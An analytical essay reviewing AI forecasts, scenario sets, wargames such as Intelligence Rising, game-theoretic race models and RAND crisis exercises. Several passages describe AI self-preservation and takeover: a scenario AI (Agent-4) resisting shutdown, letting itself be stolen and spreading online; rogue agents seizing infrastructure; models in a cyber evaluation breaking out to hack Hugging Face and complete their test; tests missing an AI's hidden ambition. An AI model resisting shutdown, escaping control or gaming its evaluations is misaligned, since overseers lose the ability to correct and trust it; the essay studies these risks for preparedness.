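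By August 2026, AI Futures Project had two further ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive. One extends the growth in AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team prefers, uses "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

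The current uplift from AI is uncertain. METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic found an average of 4, but employees of an AI company may overestimate how much its product helps them.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a modest reason, because the same few people chose the inputs and the methods share much of the same underlying model. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may have favoured their existing views without realising it. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

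Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, the milestones could arrive later without the model being wrong.

A single bad input can also spoil a complicated forecast. In the comments on the grading post, a reader quotes Alexander's retrospective on an earlier, influential forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She had predicted the growth in spending and computing power quite well, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. The actual figure was closer to 200%, and that error was enough to make the overall estimate wrong.

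### When several superhuman AIs compete

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variation on *AI 2027* by Steven Veld. It changes two main assumptions: two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists when people decide to shut it down. Veld kept the dates the same to make the effects of these changes easier to see.

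Competition first makes matters worse. One rival releases an unreliable system to keep up, and a flaw in its code kills four hospital patients. But this early accident leads to more spending on safety, and the other rival, Elaris Labs, develops an AI that really is aligned.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its disloyalty, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and forms an alliance with China's leading AI. The US president orders Agent-4 shut down after the American systems have tested one another. Agent-4 then spreads its code across the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept.

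The misaligned AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over and that their position will weaken as the aligned AI improves, so they try to turn the rising tension into open conflict. Iran attacks an American company's data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. When the United States retaliates only in a limited way, the misaligned AIs offer a deal instead. They leave Earth to humanity and its AI, and take three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

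Everyone on Earth therefore escapes the extinction that occurs in the race ending, but humanity permanently loses most of what it might have had. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. It is drastic and irreversible damage to humanity's potential, but it may not meet Greaves's test of being nearly as bad as early extinction, because a quarter of the universe is far more than early extinction would leave.

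The variation does not show that competition between AIs makes people safer. Veld also assumed that alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, that the US government reacts more competently, and that AI is better at persuasion, and any of these might account for part of the difference. He says that the deal could have collapsed into a world war, and that he chose the version in which it holds mainly because that version was easier to work out. Two other endings he tried ran into problems, and he doesn't know whether the final result reflects how the world works or the limits of his imagination.

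### Sets of alternative futures

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* starts with two variables: whether AI speeds up its own development or progress becomes gradual, and whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. These would give four combinations, but the paper also considers further factors and arrives at five futures, each with two endings.

In the "Plateau" scenario, companies run short of good training data, investment collapses and the leading developer risks everything on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI becomes a cheap and useful tool, and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar system that anyone can download. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments. In "Big AI", a few companies control the systems everyone depends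 on, and in one ending even governments cannot challenge them.

A European official could use these endings to test a policy of supporting openly available models. The policy works well in the first ending of "Plateau", where such models keep prices low. In the second, it does great damage unless the country has also invested in cyber defence. The official therefore has a reason to fund that defence even without knowing which ending is more likely.

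The five scenarios also allow for error about the pace of progress. In "Plateau", AI levels off by late 2026. The AI Futures Project's measurements suggest otherwise, which makes that scenario look less likely, but planners can still use the other four.

MIRI, the OECD and the UK government built their scenarios around different questions. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) divides its scenarios by how governments act. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026) focuses on what AI will be able to do, and the UK Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) combines technical and political uncertainties.

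| Set | What varies | Treatment of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress; concentration of control; further factors | Warns that people could lose control of powerful AI, among several other dangers |
| MIRI | Whether states halt dangerous development, race in a national project, leave it to companies or sabotage one another | Central: its authors judge that only the halt keeps the risk acceptable |
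| OECD | Whether progress in AI's abilities stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | Largely outside its scope |
| UK Government Office for Science | Capability; ownership and access; safety; how widely people use AI; international relations | None of its five futures ends in extinction, though the office does not rule out an existential threat |

The number of catastrophic futures in a set does not show how likely they are. MIRI's conclusion depends on its existing view that superintelligence built by present methods would probably escape human control, and a reader who doubts this could rank the same four branches differently. The British set is equally weak evidence that extinction is unlikely, because officials chose its futures to help ministers plan for a range of problems.

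The OECD and British scenarios also stop at 2030. Gradual disempowerment might take decades, so in 2030 a world heading for permanent loss of control could look much like one where AI had simply become useful.

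## Simulations of a race to build advanced AI

In a strategy game, different people decide what each government and company does, whereas in a scenario the writer decides for all of them. The players' choices may ruin a plan that seemed sound in writing. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercises both have players act out a race to build advanced AI. Researchers have also studied the race with mathematical models, which replace the players with assumptions about what each country wants.

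### How a game produces evidence

Players take roles, receive goals and resources, and choose what to do each turn. They can hide some moves from one another. Someone then decides the results of the moves, a step game designers call adjudication. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe several ways to do it. A facilitator can simply decide, a table of each side's resources can guide the decision, or separate adjudicators can rule on the moves so that nobody suspects the facilitator of taking sides.

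Secret moves let organisers see choices that people might not admit to in a discussion. Suppose two players, each representing a country, publicly agree to stop training larger AI models, and each then writes down in private whether to comply. If one cheats, a real person chose to do so under some pressure, but the adjudicator decides whether the other player finds out. The results of a game therefore depend on both how people behave and what the organisers assume about the world.

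A teaching game succeeds if players come away understanding the subject better, and the facilitator can bend the rules to help them. Testing a hypothesis requires stricter controls. To test whether inspections make agreements last, organisers might randomly assign 40 similar groups, half to games with inspections and half without, keep everything else the same and count how many agreements collapse. Gruetzemacher and colleagues class Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, though they also use it to explore possible futures because players can try almost anything.

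### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Four teams usually play, representing the United States, China, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Most groups have eight to 12 players. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours, and its designers have struggled to make a shorter version work.

Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. The limit of two actions forces teams to set priorities. For example, a government that uses one action on chip supplies and the other on winning an election has none left for AI safety.

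Research moves the teams along a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on earlier ones. It has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New applications create "concerns", or harmful side effects, which teams can use actions to reduce.

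The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power (roughly, its influence, military strength and hacking ability). These partly determine whether a team's action succeeds. A separate score for global stability starts at seven out of ten. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll usually helps determine whether the system is safe.

### What happened in 43 games

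The games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. To collect the lessons, each of the three facilitators first listed his observations alone. A fourth researcher, who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which they grouped the observations into themes. This procedure gave each facilitator a chance to disagree, but they had been sharing lessons for years, so their memories are not independent.

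They describe how often things happened mostly in words:

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Theft of AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
| States racing through companies they support | Most games |
| Direct competition between states, often after nationalising companies | A large minority of games |
| China seizing Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
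| The trailing side attacking to stop the leader | "Quite a few" games |
| Use of nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly | Few games, usually with at least one side cheating |
| A team delaying deployment because of imminent safety concerns | None |

The last row is striking because the facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game, and many players already knew the arguments about AI safety. Some groups paused before anyone reached the top of the technology tree, and the facilitators recall that this often prevented a catastrophe. Stopping seems to have been much harder for a team that was about to win.

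Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, and that the best chances came from years of building trust followed by a treaty with strict verification. Even then, a dice roll usually decided how the game ended. Their analysis doesn't include a count of how many games ended well or badly.

The rules also made a safe outcome less likely when more than one team built radically transformative AI. Several teams often reached it on the final turn. Each then rolled dice separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to make the overall outcome unsafe. If each team had a 70% chance of success, to use an invented figure, the outcome would be safe 70% of the time with one team, 49% with two and 34% with three.

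### How the rules and players shape the results

The simulation's design partly explains some of the recurring patterns. The designers made companies race ahead and cause new problems unless governments regulated early or prepared for what was coming, so it is not surprising that governments usually fell behind. Still, the players had several turns to notice the problem, and most kept reacting to the last crisis instead of preparing for the next.

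The rules also count soft, hard and cyber power towards winning, so players representing states may seek power because the rules reward it, whatever they think a real government would do. Every team has a cyber-power score, which makes hacking an obvious move, so the frequency of theft in the games is poor evidence of its frequency in reality. But players who had managed a safe and successful programme for hours sometimes lost everything because they had neglected security, and a real company could check whether its own plan has that weakness.

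The designers made AI progress faster than they expected, partly so that world politics would stay familiar throughout a game. They later found, to their dismay, that the faster pace was more accurate than the one they had expected. This accuracy was a useful accident of the game's design, not a result of anything the players did.

Players also bring their own views. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five games at conferences took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. One person asked to play China because they wanted to outmanoeuvre the United States, partly to teach people in AI safety a lesson about trusting ruthless rivals. That game ended with China invading the United States.

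The same problem affects the facilitators' findings about real countries. They found that players portrayed China as more consistent than the United States and at least as serious about safety, while a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements. Gruetzemacher also told Axios that races are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. But most players were European or American, and the facilitators acknowledge that players who act confidently may not be acting accurately. Even Americans, they found, struggled to switch between presidents of different parties. The findings are better evidence of what the players expected of each government than of how the governments would behave.

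### Exercises in which a person plays the AI

The AI Futures Project's exercises include a player who represents an AI system with plans of its own, which Intelligence Rising does not. The AI researcher Steven Adler played that role in a game with about a dozen people, whose roles included a US president, the president's chief of staff and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. AI's abilities grew at the pace described in *AI 2027*, and each half-hour round covered a few months. A facilitator from the project guided the game.

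A dice roll determined the AI's starting values. Adler's character was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. The other players could try to steer events towards a peaceful ending, which the rules allowed but did not guarantee.

Drawing the AI's goal at random prevents the person playing the AI from choosing to be a villain, but it also makes the results depend on the list of possible goals and the chance of drawing each one. If there is a 60% chance of drawing a goal that leads to conflict with humans, players will meet a dangerous AI in about 60% of games. Even if this happened in exactly 60 out of 100 games, the percentage would still be an assumption of the designers.

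In 2026 another player compared two of the project's exercises. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, which the AIs won easily, China was the worried and competent government, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable.

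The player attributes this to China's weak bargaining position. The United States had more computing power and could hope to win the race if talks failed, so American leaders who didn't worry about an AI takeover had no reason to accept China's offer. China couldn't persuade Brazil to support its proposal, because Brazil feared opposing the United States. When the Americans proposed a pause, China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits.

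This explanation is plausible, but each result comes from a single game. If a pause had a 50% chance of working whichever country led it, a pair of games would still show an American success and a Chinese failure a quarter of the time. The China-led game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. Separating these causes would take more games with the same starting date. There seems to be no public tally of how the project's exercises have ended.

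In the second game, the fictional companies' safety tests missed the AI's ambition. The AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits, and the companies tested mainly for outrageous behaviour, which it would have avoided anyway. Real developers can check their tests for the same gap without knowing how likely the rest of the story is.

### Can anyone play a superintelligence?

Adler acknowledges that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. If he could devise its best moves, it would not be much more intelligent than he is. Any game that continues past the arrival of superintelligence has this problem, however expert its players.

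The obvious effect is to make the results too mild. A person playing the AI may overlook an easy route to power, or a weakness in the humans' defences. If the humans win such a game, they have beaten another human, which is weak evidence that they could beat a system that thinks better and faster than any of the players.

But the results can also be too severe. A facilitator who can't explain how a move would work might let it succeed because the AI is supposed to be brilliant. In the China-led game, for example, the AIs gained influence by advising everyone with power and exploiting conflicts between humans, but the player who described it wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. Physical obstacles are also easy to overlook in a half-hour round. A player can announce that the AI has built a million robots without accounting for the large amounts of metal, electricity and skilled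 work required.

The humans in a game are also weaker than their real counterparts. A dozen players with half an hour can't investigate as much as a government with thousands of specialists, who might also have trustworthy AI tools. An AI that one person controls may cooperate with itself better than many real AI systems would. The project has tried to allow for this by giving some AIs different instructions, which brought them into conflict. In the China-led game, the five largest groups of AIs held about 90% of the world's computing power, so the game treated the AI population as a few main groups. That simplification would fail if the systems within a group pursued thousands of separate goals.

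These errors may not cancel out, and nobody knows which is larger. But a human defeat is better evidence of danger than a human victory is of safety, provided independent specialists agree that each step of the AI's winning plan was realistic. If an ordinary person playing the AI can find such a plan, a superintelligence with the same goals and resources could use it or a better one.

The American-led pause succeeded differently, by stopping AI development, so the humans did not have to outwit a fully developed superintelligence. Whether a real pause would work depends mainly on politics, inspections and the AI systems that already exist, which people can simulate more convincingly than a superintelligence. Games are therefore better suited to studying the months before superintelligence than the months after it.

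### A race as a mathematical game

Mathematical race models avoid the acting problem by specifying each side's aims and calculating what it would do if it pursued them consistently. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China. Both countries would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated. But the simplest version of the model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

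Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated decisions and the possibility of a first strike, each of which makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems. If those dangers are serious enough, both countries may prefer to limit the spread of AGI.

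An earlier RAND model gives an exact condition for cooperation, though its choices are different. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by giving less attention to safety. The model uses four quantities:

- *A* is the benefit to the country that builds AGI first.
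- *B* is the benefit to the other country.
- *c* is the expected cost to each country if either accelerates, including the risk of catastrophe.
- *x* is a cautious country's chance of finishing first against one that accelerates. It is less than 50%.

Two countries that choose the same pace each have a 50% chance of finishing first. By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Staying cautious while the other country does so is the better choice if:

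*c* > (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

The right-hand side is the increase in a country's chance of winning if it races, multiplied by how much better it is to win than to come second. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 20. If a cautious country has a 25% chance against a racing one, and racing too would raise that to 50%, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table shows what happens when the shared cost is below 20 and when it is above 20.

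| Choices | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, each country gains by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stayed cautious. With a cost of 30, neither has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because its payoff would be 30 instead of 10. A higher cost makes cooperation rational but doesn't guarantee it, and each country needs a way to verify that the other is complying.

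That last result depends on the assumption that one racing country creates the full danger. The second country then adds no risk by joining the race, so even a threat of extinction would not deter it. If its acceleration added more than 20 to the harm in this example, it would do better to hold back. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future models could change.

They also assume that both countries judge the costs and benefits the same way. If American leaders instead put the cost at 10 and Chinese leaders put it at 30, the Americans race whatever China does. Chinese leaders, expecting this, race too, even though they believe the result is terrible. The China-led exercise had a similar problem, because China's concern could not change what the Americans thought they stood to gain.

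The model doesn't provide a value for *c*. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 on this scale, *c* is 10 when the chance of catastrophe is 1% and 30 when it is 3%. The superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave probabilities of extinction that differed by more than a factor of three. Two analysts could therefore accept every equation in the model and still disagree about whether cooperation is rational.

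Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the risks of racing are necessarily high. A country would race mainly because superintelligence might give it a decisive military advantage. But the same advantage would give rivals a reason to go to war, and a race would also make loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They conclude that countries face a problem of trust, much like the one in the right-hand column of the table, and that cooperation would serve their interests better than racing.

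### What changes when the race lasts for years

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, cooperation is stable when:

((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

Here *C* is what each country earns per round when both are cautious, and *F* is what a country earns per round by accelerating alone. With the earlier figures and a cost of 10, the square brackets contain 10. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, *C* has to exceed *F* by at least about 1.1. If that chance is only 50%, *C* has to exceed *F* by at least 10. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems distant. With a cost of 30, the brackets contain −10, and cooperation can survive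 even if a country earns somewhat more per round by racing alone.

A country can also threaten to race permanently if the other breaks an agreement. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat can sustain cooperation as long as both countries are better off in the meantime when both are cautious than when both race. It works only if each country can detect cheating. It also fails in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, because nobody can punish cheating in that round, so players expect it and have no reason to cooperate in earlier rounds. Intelligence Rising ends after a few hours, so some of the betrayals in its closing minutes may happen because players know the game is about to end.

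*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) changes the payoffs in another way. If investments in safety become more valuable as more countries share them, a suitably designed agreement can make cooperation each country's best choice, whatever the others do. Abraham and colleagues' model doesn't include that benefit. In Intelligence Rising, companies often tried to make others pay for safety research, but the facilitators thought sharing the research was worthwhile even if some teams contributed nothing.

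Sarah Kreps questions whether slowing down is the right aim. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. If she is right, acceleration would not necessarily cause the shared harm on which Abraham and colleagues' results depend.

Analyses also differ on the effects of sabotage. In Root's basic model, it is a trap that leaves both countries worse off. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that the threat of sabotage could bring stability. They propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state would not bid for dominance because its rivals could disable its AI projects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance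 and resilience to threats of preventive war. In Intelligence Rising, the possibility of attack did not reliably deter the leading team, and fighting, when it broke out, never improved the outcome.

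## Crisis exercises with officials

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as a US president's senior advisers and have two hours to work out what is happening in a crisis and recommend a response. The crisis has already begun when the exercise starts, whereas in a race game the players' choices can cause or prevent a catastrophe.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains why RAND runs these exercises. AGI could have very large effects, but nobody can predict what form they will take, so the US government will probably make much of its policy in response to particular incidents, which it can still prepare for. This reasoning assumes that the first serious incident leaves a working government that can learn from it, which would not be true of the biological attack in *AI 2027*'s race ending.

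### How a "Day After" exercise works

RAND adapted the format from an older method of its own. Ten to 16 players take part, without preparing beforehand. They sit as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The exercise then has four steps:

1. An expert briefs the players on intelligence and news reports about the crisis and answers their questions.
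2. The players discuss what the crisis means for the country, consider options from their fictional staffs and recommend a response.
3. A second briefing moves the story on, usually for the worse, and the players advise again.
4. The facilitator asks them to look back at their first recommendation. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

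A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts who watched it then search the notes for the issues that the players' advice depended on, the capabilities they wanted, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished existed. The analysts also include needs they inferred from the discussion, so the lists are partly their own interpretation.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so good advice in the first turn doesn't improve the second. Unlike in Intelligence Rising, no facilitator adjudicates the players' recommendations. The exercise can therefore show that players felt they lacked a plan, but not that the plan would have worked. It also can't show how likely the crisis is. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. By October 2025 his team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which runs the series, now says it has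 run hundreds of simulations.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times from spring 2025 and published the results that October. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

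All four groups tried to identify the attacker, because their advice depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to block Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI agent outside human control | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

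These responses conflict, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help in shutting down networks. Smith and colleagues don't report how many groups would have confronted China in the first turn, so we can't tell from the exercises how often experienced people would make that mistake.

The players also looked for steps that would be worth taking no matter who was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures could still do harm, and the players asked for estimates of the damage emergency action would do to society and the economy.

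In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

All four groups now wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, an option that Vermeer, who co-wrote the RAND report, has examined separately. All four thought they would need China's cooperation and that the two governments should set up a private channel for such an emergency in advance. Players also wanted to understand the agents' motives, partly so they could try to communicate with them.

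According to Smith and colleagues, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The government had little ability to shut down vulnerable machines. It would have to know which machines were in use and work with the companies that made and ran them, some of them abroad. An infected machine might not obey a shutdown command, so some players wanted physical switches, though two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. Players in one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to organise a response.

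Some players in every group expected the defenders to need their own AI. That would make a general shutdown harder to choose, because turning off data centres to stop the agents could also disable the defenders' AI.

The players were pessimistic about a situation that RAND had made very bad. By the time they knew what they were fighting, the agents were already all over the world. The exercise is much weaker evidence about whether people could contain a system they found earlier, while it was running in one place.

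Two groups discussed what ordinary people should do, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that this could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

A much smaller incident has since shown how attribution can work in practice. According to *Red Kraken*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models taking a cyber evaluation had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to complete their test. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Attribution took about as long as it does in RAND's story, but a company can examine its own records, and a government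 facing agents that nobody admitted to running might need far longer.

### What players did in other crises

In the Two Moonshots scenario, US intelligence reports that China plans to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found in six runs that players who worried more about falling behind China advised speeding up American AI or holding back China's, while those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

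The players in effect disagreed about how large the shared cost of racing was (*c* in Abraham and colleagues' model). RAND's briefing didn't settle this, so a different mix of players could have given the president different advice after hearing the same facts.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions of the Cyber Surprise exercise held in 2025 and reports that players were strikingly willing to escalate. In the scenario, China has built an AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and American intelligence agencies are losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the agencies' remaining access before it disappeared.

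The crisis began when China improved its defences, so a rival's defensive use of AI may be enough to make a government consider attacking. The players never learned who had launched the cyberattacks. It could have been an AI that its operators no longer controlled, in which case the United States might have retaliated against a government that had not ordered the attacks and whose help it needed.

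In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, but surveillance would help in either case and in a natural pandemic. Vermeer recommended surveillance in his work on extinction for much the same reason.

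Cyber Surprise is also one of the five scenarios in RAND's 2026 synthesis of 26 games on loss of control. The other four are Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. RAND presents loss of control as part of a wider breakdown in which "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". RAND asks what governments and others should prepare beforehand, which decisions would matter most once the breakdown began, and which plans they would need to get through it. On this view, officials might have to contain an AI system while the economy was failing and the public had stopped trusting them, so a technically sound plan could still fail if it assumed functioning markets and a cooperative public.

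RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another set of 26 games, on economic disruption. Both sets include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap, so some games may appear in both. In nearly every game in the economic set, players warned that AGI could replace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment benefits could respond. They also repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and gain control of political decisions. These outcomes resemble gradual disempowerment, which crisis exercises are poorly suited to studying because a slow loss of influence might never prompt an emergency meeting.

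Attribution was also a problem in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which covers seven games. In the games' scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell genuine protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. Attribution was a central problem in three of the scenarios, but all three stories make the attacker hard to identify. They therefore show how much attribution would matter in such a crisis, but not how often it would be an issue in real crises.

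### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

In the European exercises, the players know from the start that criminals are responsible. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise in each of the three countries. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the cabinet.

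The crisis concerns FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has public backing and funding from the players' own government. Criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government can at least pressure the developer. In the second, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone can download and run. The government loses most of its leverage, because restricting FlowGPT no longer keeps criminals from using a model that capable.

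The players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a bad period of ordinary crime. To act against the developer, they would have had to admit that the government had backed a dangerous product and accept the economic damage. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer told them. Shamir and colleagues list these problems among the main issues, but not attribution.

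The Americans, too, had wanted a government team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, perhaps with help from AI companies. Both American and European players wanted better-protected infrastructure, plans for informing the public and international arrangements in place before a crisis began. The Europeans preferred to give specific, practical advice to the people most at risk rather than issue general warnings. They debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

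Some of the differences come from the two scenarios. An American group might also have argued about whether FlowGPT was causing a national crisis, and German officials might have argued about China if RAND had given them Robot Insurgency. To learn whether the countries really differ, RAND would have to run the same scenario in each. The European scenario also concerns misuse of a model that does what its users ask, so those exercises show how officials handle a dangerous model but not how they would contain one that resisted them.

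### RAND's proposals for an emergency response

RAND had examined the same weaknesses without running a game in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025). The report divides the problem into detecting a loss of control, escalating it to the people who can act, and containing the system.

| Stage | Weakness RAND identified | Related difficulty in the exercises |
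|---|---|---|
| Detection | Outsiders do little to check developers' tests | European players depended on the developer's account of its model |
| Escalation | No clear threshold says when an incident is an emergency | European players debated whether they were in a crisis |
| Containment | Measures may fail once a system controls many resources | American players doubted that they could stop agents that had spread worldwide |

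The agreement is encouraging but not independent, because Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria helped write both the 2025 proposals and the European report. The organisers also chose a scenario in which no threshold had been agreed, so the players were bound to face that problem.

RAND recommends that developers write rules for escalating an incident, rehearse them regularly, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. It says governments should consider requiring developers to report incidents, and should protect employees who raise concerns. It also asks governments to agree on a definition of loss of control with developers and others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* found that November that there was still no agreed definition.

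Other papers have started to fill in the missing parts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including covert scheming, deception and the manipulation of human operators. Officials would still have to decide how much deception, by which systems, should bring ministers together. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* offers eight criteria to apply in sequence and tests them on real incidents. A low threshold would cause false alarms, and after several of these officials might hesitate in a real emergency. A high threshold might bring them together only after the agents had spread, as in Robot Insurgency.

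In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher, who analysed the Intelligence Rising games, observes that very little work covers what happens after control is lost. His framework for this stage combines response, which means containing the system and neutralising the threat, with resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that a failure to contain it does less damage. The players who wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care were asking for resilience.

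### How much weight the players' answers can bear

Officials were a minority of the people who played Robot Insurgency.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

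Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. Smith and colleagues often say how many groups raised an issue but not which ones, so readers can't compare the officials in the fourth run with the mostly junior analysts in the third.

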